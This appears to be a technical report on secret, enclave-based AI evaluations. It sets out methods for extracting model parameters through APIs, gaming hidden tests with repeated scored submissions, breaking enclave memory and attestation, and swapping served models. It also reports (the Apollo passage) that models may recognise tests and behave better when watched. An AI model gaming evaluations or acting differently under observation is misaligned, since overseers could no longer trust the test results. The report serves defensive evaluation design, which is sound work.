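| Hashmarks | Answers only | Yes, since the developer runs the test | The answers are hard to guess | About a minute on one core per answer |

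## What the results themselves reveal

Secure multi-party computation is designed so that neither party learns more than the output reveals, and a sound enclave offers similar protection. Neither method can limit what the output reveals. A test result depends on both the questions and the weights, so anyone who receives it learns a little about each. How much they can learn depends on the form of the result and on how many results the parties release over time.

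### How much a result can carry

A result with N possible values can carry at most log₂ N bits of information. The evaluator's score is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, so it carries at most

log₂ 1,001 ≈ 10 bits.

Responses can carry far more. If the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 100,000, identifying one token takes about 17 bits. A thousand responses of 500 tokens each could therefore carry

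1,000 × 500 × 17 = 8.5 million bits,

or about 1 megabyte. A model with 100 billion weights of one byte each takes up 100 gigabytes. Even if every bit of the responses described the weights, they would hold only about a hundred-thousandth of the model.

The table extends this calculation to other results of the same test. The last row assumes a model with 80 layers, each of which passes on 8,192 two-byte numbers per token.

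| What leaves the protected run | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| One pass or fail for the whole test | 1 bit |
| The exact score | 10 bits |
| A pass or fail for each question | 1,000 bits |
| The full responses | 1 megabyte |
| The probability of every possible next token, at 2 bytes each | 100 gigabytes |
| The numbers that every layer passes on | 655 gigabytes |

These are upper limits, and an honest run would fall far below most of them. If both parties already expect a score of about 600, with chance typically moving it by about 15 either way, learning the exact score gives them about 6 bits instead of 10. Responses are mostly ordinary language, which is partly predictable, and most of the information in them is about the subject of the question. Using the full capacity would require hiding code in the run to turn weights into tokens, and the limits are useful because they hold even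 then. In the earlier example, hidden scoring code leaked a weight in the decimals of 612.000000371. Rounding the score to a whole number reduces its capacity to 10 bits.

Results that carry only a few bits of information can still reveal something valuable, such as the size of a model's layers, which a competitor might pay well to know. A competitor could also train its own model to imitate the responses, without needing the weights.

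Responses threaten the test's secrecy more than the model's, because a long answer reveals most of the question. It therefore matters who receives them. In the Gemini pilot, only the evaluator received the responses. The Attestable Audits protocol of Schnabl and colleagues avoids the problem by releasing a single combined result.

### Recovering part of a model from its outputs

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that a customer could learn exact details of a commercial model through its API. In its last step, a language model converts an internal list of numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The list is much shorter than the vocabulary. In the largest of Meta's first LLaMA models, it has 8,192 numbers, while the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The scores can therefore vary in only as many independent directions as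 the list has numbers. With enough outputs, the researchers could count these directions and so learn the length of the list, known as the model's width. A similar calculation recovered the weights of the last layer, except for a transformation that the outputs don't determine.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports that OpenAI's small models ada and babbage had widths of 1,024 and 2,048, and that recovering their last layers cost $4 and $12. The researchers also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They estimated that recovering the last layers of these versions would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but did not try.

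The last layer is a small part of a large model. For the LLaMA model above, which has 65 billion parameters, it would be

8,192 × 32,000 ≈ 262 million weights,

or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method to a second layer.

The attack relied on two API features. One showed customers the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, and the other let them make chosen tokens more or less likely. The researchers warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

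Evaluators have good uses for the same probabilities. Bucknall and colleagues mention the Brier score, which measures how close a model's probabilities come to the correct answers. In an enclave, the evaluator's code can compute the score and release only that. If the code instead exported every probability for 500,000 tokens, the evaluator would have more than enough data to work out the model's width.

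### How repeated scores reveal a test

The developer can also learn about the test from its scores. Suppose a test has n yes-or-no questions, and the developer submits several answer sheets filled in by tossing a coin. Each sheet gets about half the answers right, but the score typically differs from half by about √n / 2, which is about 16 on a test of 1,000 questions. A sheet that scores 516 is slightly better than guessing on this test. If a sheet scores 484, the developer can reverse every answer to get 516.

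After reversing all the sheets that scored below half, the average sheet is right on a share of the questions equal to

1/2 + 1/√(2πn),

or about 51.3% on 1,000 questions. The next step is to take a majority vote of the sheets on each question. On average, the correct answer gets k/√(2πn) more votes than half, while chance moves the count by about √k / 2. Dividing the first number by the second gives

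√(2k / πn).

The advantage therefore grows faster than the noise as the number of sheets rises. While this ratio is small, the majority is right with a probability of about

1/2 + (1/π) × √(k/n).

With 100 sheets and 1,000 questions, the combined sheet would score 60%. The cheat would need about four times as many sheets to double that 10-point gain over chance. The combined sheet uses no knowledge of the subject, so the same guessing method would score 50% on new questions.

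Blum and Hardt (2015) proved in *The Ladder* that the gain from a simpler version of this attack grows with √(k/n). That version discards the sheets that score below half, and would score about 57% here. They also simulated it on a competition with 12,000 answers, 4,000 of which counted towards the public score. The public score rose quickly with the number of submissions, while the score on the other 8,000 stayed at the level of guessing.

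In competitions like these, contestants can see the questions but not the answers. A developer whose model runs in an enclave can't see the questions either, so it can't fill in an answer sheet. The developer could still cheat in nearly the same way, by submitting 100 programs that each scramble the text of a question differently and answer yes or no based on the result. It could then submit one more program that contains all 100 and takes their majority vote, reversing the answers of those that scored below half. That program would score about 60% on the secret test, even though no one had seen a question.

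An evaluator would surely notice a developer submitting 100 models that guess at random. It would be harder to notice a developer who made small random changes to a real model and kept the ones that raised its score. But this would take many runs, and when the answers are essays or programs, a random change rarely turns a wrong answer into a right one. So the formula is a poor guide to what an ordinary developer would gain, though it shows why nobody should give developers unlimited exact scores.

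The ARC Prize contests are a more realistic case. They returned roughly 10,000 scores on 100 private tasks, or 100 scores per task, compared with 0.1 per question in the coin-tossing example. But the scores went to many competing teams, and each answer was a whole grid of colours that nobody could guess, so we can't use the formula to work out how much the contestants learned.

### Limiting what scores give away

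Fitting a model to the peculiarities of one test is called overfitting. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, connect it to the number of bits that earlier results carried. Suppose a developer builds a model without knowing anything about a test of 1,000 randomly chosen questions. The chance that its score is more than 10 points too high is at most e⁻²⁰, or about 2 in a billion. If the developer has already received b bits of results, those results could have led it to any of 2ᵇ different models, and the chance is at most

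2ᵇ × e⁻²⁰.

After two exact scores of 10 bits each, the limit is only 0.2%. After a third, it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. If the evaluator released only a pass or fail each time, it could give out 20 results before the limit reached 0.2%. The calculation assumes the worst possible use of every bit, but it explains why rounding scores and limiting submissions both help.

Only coarse rounding would do much to stop Blum and Hardt's attack, which still works if scores are accurate to within about 1/√n for n questions, or 3.2 percentage points for 1,000 questions. Rounding to the nearest whole percent would therefore make little difference. Rounding to the nearest 10% would give nearly every random answer sheet the same score, but it would also give the same score to many models that the evaluator wants to tell apart.

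Blum and Hardt's own remedy, the Ladder, releases a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a margin of 2 percentage points, scores can improve only about 50 times, however many models the participant submits. The error in the best score is then at most of the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3),

which grows very slowly with the number of submissions k. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's ordinary scores. It also held up well in the simulated attack.

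However, the proven guarantee is weak for a small test. With 100 submissions and 1,000 questions, the full formula allows an error of more than 30 percentage points, which is more than the coin-tossing attack would cause with no protection. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting on small tests. Participants can also bypass the Ladder by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of questions needed for a given accuracy rises in proportion to the number of accounts.

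The Ladder suits contests better than safety tests. Contest organisers don't need the score of an entry that failed to improve, but a safety evaluator may urgently need to report that a new model did worse than the last one.

The reusable holdout, designed by Dwork and colleagues, uses two sets of questions, a practice set that the developer can see and a secret set called the holdout. For each model, a program compares the average scores on the two sets. If they are close, it returns only the practice score, so the developer learns little more than that the two agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the secret score with random noise added. After it has done this a fixed number of times, the program stops answering. AILuminate already has the practice and hidden prompts this method needs.

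In theory, the program can answer a number of queries that grows exponentially with the size of the secret set, provided that few of them overfit. But even with the smallest budget, the proof requires a secret set of about 1.4 million questions to keep 100 answers within 10 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. The researchers did not try to minimize the constants in their proof, so the method probably works with fewer questions, but an evaluator with 1,000 can't rely on the guarantee.

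Retiring each question after one use gives the simplest guarantee. If the developer has never received a result that depended on a question, earlier scores cannot have helped it with that question. The evaluator has to keep writing new questions of similar difficulty, which is expensive when each one takes a specialist days to write. For a test of 1,000 questions, I expect a strict limit on submissions plus occasional new questions to work better than either algorithm.

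### Overfitting in real competitions

Kaggle contests show how much people overfit when they aren't trying to break the test. Kaggle calculates a public score from one part of the test during the contest, and a private score from the other part to rank the entrants when it ends. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests and found little sign of overfitting. In 34 contests that measured simple accuracy, public and private scores nearly always rose together. Even among the best entries, the two scores typically differed by less than 1 percentage point.

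The contest with the most entries received 35,247 and had 249,344 public test items. The formula above predicts that one person submitting that many random answer sheets to a yes-or-no test of that size would gain about 12 points. In the actual contest, public scores closely matched private ones. In another contest, with 24,263 entries and only 3,171 public items, the best entries' private scores were about 1 point *higher* than their public scores.

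The exceptions mostly had very small or flawed tests. One contest had just 90 public items. Another had about 4,000, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) draws a more negative conclusion about public leaderboards, based partly on contests chosen because their public and private scores differed the most.

Individual teams can still overestimate their own performance. In a contest to detect the Higgs boson, the team in first place on the public ranking fell to eighth on the final one. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team had openly "played" the public ranking by adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its score.

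Blum and Hardt suggest why this isn't more common. If contestants use the score only to check whether their latest entry clearly beats their best one, they are in effect following the Ladder's rule on their own.

Kaggle contestants can see the test questions, so a developer that cannot should find it even harder to overfit. But developers have more money at stake, and secret tests are often much smaller than Kaggle's. Releasing a few total scores a year probably poses little risk to an evaluator, and a developer that can read the questions poses a much greater one.

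### Letting evaluators look inside the model

Some tests need more than scores and responses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes black-box access, which covers only a model's inputs and outputs, from white-box access, which includes its weights, architecture and activations (the numbers its layers pass on as it runs). Gray-box access is between the two. Developers rarely grant outsiders more than black-box access.

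Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that evaluators need white-box access because some models recognise when they are being tested. A model may behave better during a test without mentioning the test in its written reasoning. With access to the activations, evaluators can look for signs that the model recognises the test, or alter the activations to see whether its behaviour changes. Apollo would benefit from such access, but the problem it describes is real, and keeping the questions secret does not solve it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also says white-box access is likely to give the most accurate risk assessments, and suggests it for cases such as a sudden jump in a model's abilities.

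*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) discusses how outsiders could examine a model's internals securely. Tlaie then worked on Pour Demain's 2026 design for doing this in an enclave. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, the design lets evaluators read and change activations. In models made up of many specialised parts, called experts, evaluators can see which experts handle each token. They can also compute input gradients, which measure how much a small change in each part of the prompt would change the output.

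The added exposure is large. In the table above, the activations from a single test could take up more than six times as much space as the weights. They are also more directly connected to the weights than responses are. If a part of the model multiplies its input by one secret weight, and the evaluator sees 5 go in and 35 come out, the weight must be 7. Real layers combine thousands of weights and include non-linear steps, but the evaluator would also have hundreds of thousands of examples. Gradients can be even more revealing. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2019 finding that anyone who can compute the gradients of a simple two-layer network can copy it almost exactly. They add that such methods don't work on commercial language models.

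*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, which appears to describe Pour Demain's design, proposes limiting this exposure with a standard interface that gives evaluators useful measurements without showing them the weights. All exports would pass through a controlled channel meant to limit how much of the model anyone could reconstruct. The paper describes the enclave technology as ready for use, but the interface still needs to be built and tested.

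The best rule would probably be to analyse the activations inside the enclave and export only the conclusions. For example, the evaluator could bring a program that estimates from the activations whether the model has recognised a test. Exporting one 4-byte estimate for each of the 1,000 questions would take 4 kilobytes, compared with 655 gigabytes for the activations. This works when the evaluator knows in advance what to measure. It is much less suitable for exploratory research, because each result helps researchers decide what to look for next, and every look requires another export.

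The exported results may reveal the test questions, so someone other than the developer should check them. An automatic limit on the size of exports would reduce the need for a reviewer.

McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest reducing the 33% overhead Pour Demain measured on GLM-5.1 by sending instructions to the GPU individually only for the layers under inspection. The developer's risk is harder to judge than the overhead, because GLM-5.1's weights are public and the test gave nobody a reason to try to extract them. The extra exposure isn't worth it for an ordinary benchmark, which needs only a score or a set of responses. Access to a model's internals may be worth the risk when the aim is to find out whether the model hides dangerous abilities or behaves differently when it recognises a test, provided that the exports stay small.

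## How enclave secrecy can fail

Limiting exports protects the weights and the questions only if the enclave lets nothing else out. Since 2025, researchers have broken the memory encryption of current server chips with cheap equipment, and intruders have got into two companies that run models in enclaves. Some of these weaknesses are easy to fix, but others will last until chip makers redesign their hardware.

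### Attacks on the memory

Researchers published three physical attacks in 2025 and another in September 2026. Each uses a small circuit board fitted to the server's memory.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Memory type | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | About $50 | DDR4 | Reads and changes memory protected by Intel's SGX |
| WireTap (2025) | Up to $1,000 | DDR4 | Steals SGX attestation keys |
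| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Steals attestation keys for SGX and TDX, and other keys from AMD enclaves |
| DDRop (2026) | Under $200 | DDR5 | Reads and changes memory protected by TDX, and falsifies the record of which software started |

The costs of Battering RAM and WireTap come from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). TEE.fail and DDRop are more worrying because they target DDR5, the memory in today's cloud servers. Earlier work put the cost of the equipment for such attacks at around $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues built theirs for TEE.fail from secondhand parts (*Poster*, 2026).

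An attacker who can read an enclave's memory may get the questions, the responses and any weights that pass through the processor on their way to the GPU. Stealing an attestation key could do even more damage. Chuang and colleagues could use a key from one fully updated machine to sign false reports for computers with no protection. They also passed Nvidia's check by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer.

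A dishonest host could therefore buy a similar server, steal its key and use the key to sign a report for an ordinary computer, all without touching the server in the data centre. Our evaluator would check the certificate, the signature and the hashes, find them all correct, and send its 1,000 questions to a machine whose owner could read them.

DDRop can also fool this check. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the attack's inventors, who include researchers at Google, made a machine they controlled look as if it had started with trusted software. They planned to publish their designs and code.

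These attacks are possible because chipmakers gave up some protection to cover more memory. Intel's older SGX chips for PCs could detect changes to the encrypted memory, but protected only up to 512 megabytes. The server versions protect up to a terabyte but lack that safeguard. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that a software update cannot change how existing chips encrypt memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), the Battering RAM researchers also think a real defence would take a fundamental redesign.

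Neither manufacturer treats the attacks as faults in its product. Intel (2025) says that its memory encryption was never meant to stop an attacker with physical access, and it did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the later attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope.

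Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." Enclave makers published this limit on physical security years ago, so they have not broken a promise. But Schneier's objection is what matters to the many customers who use enclaves so that they don't have to trust whoever owns the machine.

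### Why it matters who owns the machine

TEE.fail and DDRop require both physical access to the server and control of its software. An outside thief would have trouble getting both, but the owner of a data centre already has them. An ordinary customer can usually accept this risk, because a cloud company has little to gain from spying on one customer and a great deal to lose.

In a double-blind evaluation, the machine's owner may be one of the two parties that the enclave is supposed to stop from seeing each other's secrets. In the Gemini pilot, Google developed the model and owned the machine. Nothing suggests that Google tampered with the hardware, but a developer would be more tempted to do so if the test were a famous benchmark and the model a new flagship.

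If the evaluator owned the machine instead, the weights would be at risk. They are worth far more than any test, so few developers would accept this. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary, the RAND report on protecting weights requires enclaves for the most dangerous models to include protection against physical attacks. Intel's and AMD's current server chips don't meet that requirement by themselves.

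Companies that rely on enclaves have responded to TEE.fail by checking where a machine is. Phala (2025), which runs models in enclaves, said the attack showed that attestation alone does not prove a machine's location. Some services now require evidence that the machine is in a secure data centre. A stricter option is to accept only individual processors on an approved list. Intel says machine owners can help by identifying which chips' certificates they hold.

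These checks would stop someone from cheating by signing reports with a key from a server in a garage. They are much less useful if the evaluator distrusts the data centre's owner, because a machine in that owner's building would pass them.

Intel also offers a stricter memory mode on its newer server processors, which it says can add protection against attacks like Battering RAM. DDRop demonstrates reading a victim's memory only in TDX's default mode. The parties would be sensible to insist on the stricter mode, although Intel does not claim that it stops attacks that only read the encrypted memory, such as TEE.fail.

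Physical inspection is the most direct remedy. The evaluator could send a technician to open the server before the test, look for added hardware and seal the case. An inspection after the test could miss Battering RAM, which KU Leuven (2025) warns leaves no trace. Someone would have to watch the machine or check the seals until the enclave had shut down. Cloud companies don't normally let customers do this, but a developer that wanted an evaluator's endorsement could make an exception for one machine.

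### Breaches at Phala and NEAR AI

Intruders have also bypassed enclaves without physical access. In November 2026, Phala disclosed that an attacker could read customers' requests even though, as Kang points out, the enclave hardware had worked as designed.

Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains that the server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave's protection. The attacker also had to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the enclave. An open-source developer had reported similar problems with bypass modes at Phala before. Until 11 November, OpenRouter had been sending Phala about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, and after that it sent none. (Phala had a separate incident in June. In Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026), the company said an attacker had altered some customers' protected machines through its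 management interface and might have read secrets stored in their settings.)

NEAR AI, another company that runs models this way, was using an enclave, but an intruder exploited a flaw in the software inside it. The flaw was in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, and it let the intruder run code on one of the company's servers. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them on 8 November, including those in confidential mode. The company fixed the flaw on all its servers and replaced the affected passwords and keys.

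An attestation report would not have revealed the flaw to NEAR AI's customers, because the flaw was in the software they had approved. In a double-blind test, a similar intruder might get the weights as well as the questions, because the program that runs the model can access both. NEAR AI's service has to accept requests from the internet all day, but an enclave that runs one test and shuts down can accept connections from only the two parties, which gives an intruder far fewer ways in.

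Having more people review the code would help, but reviewers can still miss serious flaws. Miller reports that volunteers who reviewed NEAR AI's software had noticed by August that some administrative controls needed no password, but they missed the steps that the intruder later used. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, also missed a flaw at Venice, a service that resells access to models. The flaw would have let an insider read responses.

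Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, from 2025. None of the providers he looked at pays bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) for that software. By contrast, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a $150,000 award for a flaw in Private Cloud Compute, the system that runs Apple's AI features.

### Checks that pass when they shouldn't

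An evaluator may also draw the wrong conclusion from a genuine report. In *Attested Code, Unattested Behavior* (2026), Kang's group audited six enclave-based inference systems and found nine recurring classes of failure. In some cases, the check passed even though the server was running the wrong model. In others, nobody had checked the generation settings, or there was no evidence that the processor and the GPU had worked on the same request.

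Using the wrong model or the wrong setting makes the score invalid but doesn't expose a secret. For example, the evaluator might mark 612 of the 1,000 responses as correct and report that score for a model that never saw the questions. If nothing links the processor to the GPU, secrecy is also at risk, because the prompts and weights could end up on an unprotected GPU while a protected one elsewhere supplies the attestation report. TEE.fail exploited much the same gap.

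The remedies are fairly simple to state. The signed report should include the hashes of the model and its settings, and the evaluator's software should compare them with agreed values and refuse any GPU report that it can't link to the processor's report. It is harder to make sure that every implementation does all of this, and the number of failures in only six systems suggests that many don't.

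Even a thorough check covers only what the hardware measured. When the security company Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's enclave system, it found that the servers loaded some settings after taking the measurement. The company's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that a malicious insider at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could have used those settings to load harmful code while the attestation remained valid. The auditors advise never trusting data that the measurement leaves out, and an evaluator should ask for a list of such data before sending anything.

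The connection to the enclave can also fail. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker could make a client check a genuine enclave but send its data to a compromised machine. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the problem affects products in use, including Meta's system for WhatsApp. Trask and colleagues rely on the public key in the enclave's report to secure the connection. Someone should test that arrangement against the same attack before evaluators trust it with valuable questions.

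### Timing, message sizes and traffic between GPUs

Encryption hides the content of a message, but not when the computer sends it or how long it is. Such leaks are called side channels. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) warns that the time a model in an enclave takes to generate each token can reveal something about the text it is processing. The machine's owner is best placed to measure these times.

Message sizes reveal less, but they are easier to observe. Suppose the owner can count the tokens in each response as the GPU passes them to the processor. If responses can be up to 500 tokens long, each length carries at most about 9 bits, so the 1,000 responses in our example would reveal at most

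1,000 × 9 = 9,000 bits,

or about 1 kilobyte. Nobody could reconstruct an unpublished question from the length of its answer. A developer could, however, use the lengths to test a guess, such as whether the evaluator had reused questions from an earlier test that the developer already had.

The developer's secrets could also leak. Large models run on many GPUs, and the pattern of traffic between the GPUs depends on how the developer has divided up the model. After the 2024 pilot, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned that the timing of this traffic could reveal proprietary information about a model, and said the problem was still unsolved. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the security of links between GPUs out of their design. Newer GPUs encrypt those links, but an observer could still see how much data passes along them and when.

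A test can avoid some of these leaks more easily than a public chatbot can, because nobody is waiting for each word. The enclave can hold all the responses until the run ends, pad them to the same length and release them together. Hiding the traffic inside the machine is harder. The program would have to send the same amount of data at regular intervals, whether or not the model needed it, which would slow the test down. For an ordinary benchmark, the leak is probably too small to justify the effort. It matters more if the architecture is a valuable secret or the questions come from a short list that the developer could guess.

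### When one company has several roles

The physical attacks weaken Trask and colleagues' argument that a cloud company could break an enclave only by colluding with the chip maker, because a company with a skilled engineer and a few hundred dollars' worth of equipment may not need the chip maker's help.

Trask and colleagues are more convincing about the chip's own hidden software. Every customer gets the same software, so a cloud operator can't give one evaluator a special version that leaks. A chip maker that planted a back door would risk its whole business for one set of test questions.

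In the Gemini pilot, Google was the developer, the cloud operator and the verifier. If Google had cheated, AVERI would have had little independent evidence to expose it.

In conventional cloud services, the hardware provider, the host manager and the virtual machine operator are typically the same company or bound to each other by contract (Rezabek, 2026). The table shows how separating these roles changes whom each party has to trust. In every row, both parties also have to trust the chip makers and the code in the enclave.

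| Owner of the machine | Who checks the report | What else the evaluator has to trust | What else the developer has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | The developer's check, and that the developer doesn't tamper with the machine | Nothing |
| Developer | Each party for itself | That the developer doesn't tamper with the machine | Nothing |
| Independent cloud company | Each party for itself | That the cloud company doesn't tamper with the machine | The same |
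| Evaluator | Each party for itself | Nothing | That the evaluator doesn't tamper with the machine |

An independent verifier, such as Intel's service, would stop a developer from approving a false report. It is also cheap, so there is little excuse for future pilots not to use one. Several verifiers would be better, because the evaluator could refuse to send its questions unless all of them accepted the report. However, someone with a stolen attestation key could sign a false report that every verifier would accept, and no verifier can detect whether somebody has opened the server.

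Hosting the test at an independent cloud company would address the physical risk, because the people with access to the machine would have no stake in the test. The developer may object, because the companies with enough suitable chips are often its competitors. Google, for example, would have to put Gemini's weights on a machine owned by Amazon or Microsoft. This is easier for a developer that already rents its computers, but the company it rents from may also be one of its investors, and so have a stake in the test.

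If the developer insists on using its own machines, it could let an outside firm examine how it restricts its staff. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that Amazon did this for the system behind its Nitro Enclaves, because customers would have had trouble verifying the restrictions themselves.

### Proofs about the software

In December 2026, Kang announced Confine, which uses mathematical proofs to show what software in an enclave can and can't do. Testing and code review examine only some of the ways a program might behave, while a proof can cover all of them if its assumptions hold. Confine has two parts, each for a different program.

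Verity is a service written to be easy to verify. It runs Qwen3-0.6B, an open-weight model with 0.6 billion parameters. Kang reports proofs that a successful response depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that the server sends it only through the encrypted channel of the customer who made the request. The server therefore can't include one customer's text in another's response.

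Bastion covers an existing program, llama2.c, without changing it. The proof shows that the compiled program can't create, change or delete files, and that it can write its output only to one private channel. The proof holds for any weights that fit the layout of Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. This is especially useful for mutual secrecy, because the evaluator could rely on the proof without seeing the developer's weights.

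Such a proof could have ruled out a breach like NEAR AI's if it had covered all the software that handled requests. It would not stop a physical attack. It also would not help a customer whose provider had bypassed the enclave, unless the customer's own check detected the bypass.

The models are also very small. A trillion-parameter model is more than 100 times the size of Llama-2-7B, but the size of the software is a bigger obstacle than the number of weights. A frontier model runs on specialised code across many GPUs, and the developer changes that code often. Proofs about a small part of the system, such as the program that controls what leaves the enclave, are a more realistic goal for the next few years.

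### Running the test on several makers' chips

Repeating a test on chips from several manufacturers, as Schnabl and colleagues suggested, makes a false score less likely but a leak more likely. Suppose each type of chip has a probability p of being broken, independently of the others, and the parties use k types. The chance that a forger can falsify every run is

pᵏ,

while the chance that at least one type leaks the secrets is

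1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each type of enclave has a 5% chance of being broken, independently of the others, using three types instead of one cuts the chance of a consistent false score from 5% to about 0.01%, but raises the chance of a leak from 5% to 14%. The leak risk rises because every machine has to hold the secrets, so a thief can choose the weakest one.

Chips from different manufacturers do not fail independently. TEE.fail and DDRop each work against both Intel and AMD chips, so a second manufacturer adds less protection against forgery than the formula gives.

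The evaluator can limit its risk by running all 1,000 questions on one type of chip and repeating only 50 of them on the other types. If the responses match, the full run is probably genuine, and a leak from one of the extra machines would expose only those 50 questions. The developer can't limit its risk this way, because each machine needs the complete model. A developer worried mainly about theft should therefore prefer a single type of chip, in a building that both parties have inspected.

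## What a score from a secret test can prove

Suppose the enclave signs a report with a score of 612 out of 1,000, the developer hasn't seen the questions, and nobody has copied the weights. The report is then good evidence that one particular model gave 612 responses that satisfied one scoring rule. Secrecy alone doesn't establish the broader things customers and regulators want to know, such as whether the product on sale is safe.

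### Is it the model the public uses?

According to Bucknall and colleagues, a developer might test one version of a model and sell another because what makes a model useful to customers can conflict with what makes it do well in an audit.

Evaluators sometimes ask for a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests, to learn the most that the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. Testing this version alongside the one with safeguards also shows how much the safeguards achieve. Readers of a score need to know which version was tested.

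Even when customers use the same weights that were tested, they use them with hidden instructions (the system prompt), filters and settings. Suppose the model alone gives dangerous responses to 80 of the 1,000 questions, and a filter blocks 90% of those responses. The public would see 8. If the developer later weakened the filter to block half, the public would see 40, even though the weights and their hash had not changed.

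The signed record should include hashes of the filters, the system prompt and the settings. Developers change these often, so a score for the whole system could go out of date within weeks. An evaluator could publish one score for the model alone and another for the whole system, and repeat only the whole-system test after a change.

### Linking the tested model to the served one

The enclave's signed report can tie the score to a hash of the weights, but the developer then has to show that the public service's responses come from weights with the same hash. Publishing the hash isn't enough, because the developer could still run a different file. The developer could run the public service in enclaves, as in the last step of Attestable Audits. Otherwise, it could attach a proof to each response or let a checker rerun a sample of the responses.

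Researchers call this verifiable inference, and it received considerable attention at a workshop that the research nonprofit FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held in May 2026. Their summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), describes proving which version of a model is running as commercially useful and feasible with current methods. But enclaves and cryptographic proofs are still hard to use with the largest models. Rerunning a response also doesn't always reproduce it, because GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order and get a slightly different total.

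A checker can allow for these small differences by using Token-DiFR, a method listed by the research training programme MATS. Given 300 tokens from a full model and 300 from a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight, it ranks the copy as more suspicious over 99.9% of the time. If a checker reran 300 randomly chosen responses and could recognise every wrong one, it would have a 95% chance of catching a swap that affected 1% of all responses. This assumes the developer's log of responses is complete.

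*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the checker doesn't have to rerun the model. The provider commits to a record of the whole computation, then reveals randomly chosen parts of it. In tests on Llama-2-7B, this was much faster than a full proof, which takes minutes.

Anthropic promised in April 2026 to build a prototype that ties outputs to a specific set of weights, and it has since done so. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), the prototype runs on the systems that serve real users. While building it, the company also began signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one rare, harmless glitch.

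Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) says the aim was to stop sophisticated attackers from secretly modifying a model after training. That only requires Anthropic to check its own outputs. An outside evaluator would benefit only if Anthropic also let outsiders verify the signatures and compare them with the hash from the secret test.

### Detecting a swap from outside

An evaluator can ask the tested model and the public one the same questions and compare the responses without the developer's help. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about obscure facts at the edge of what a model knows. A model often repeats the same wrong answer to such a question, while other models tend to give different ones. In tests on 16 commercial services, the method caught all 155 substitutions in which the replacement model was in the same price class or a cheaper one. It raised no false alarms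 in 16 checks of a model against itself. One check of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67.

An evaluator could ask 200 of these questions inside the enclave, alongside the secret test, and later send them to the public API. It wouldn't matter if the developer logged them, because they aren't part of the test. Suppose the tested model repeats its own answers 90% of the time and a substitute matches them 60% of the time. The genuine model would then give about 20 mismatches and the substitute about 80. Chance typically moves the first number by only about 4, so a complete swap would be obvious. If the service sent a tenth of its requests to the substitute, the evaluator would expect

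200 × (0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.40) = 26

mismatches, which could easily be chance.

Closely related models are harder to tell apart. Fang and colleagues tested swaps between different models, but a safety evaluator would worry more about a swap between two versions of the same model, one with safety training and one without. The two versions probably know nearly the same facts, so the comparison could miss this swap.

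*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, shows how much the chance of catching a swapped model depends on the substitute. Its method looks for responses that the claimed model would have been unlikely to write. The researchers simulated services that sent 10% of 200 requests to a substitute, and caught them at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. They wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time. But in one setting, the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. The method never caught this swap when 10% of the responses came from the older release, and caught it only 7% of the time when a quarter did.

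The method also requires the claimed model's weights, which the evaluator isn't allowed to have. The evaluator could perhaps send the public service's responses back into the enclave and run the check there.

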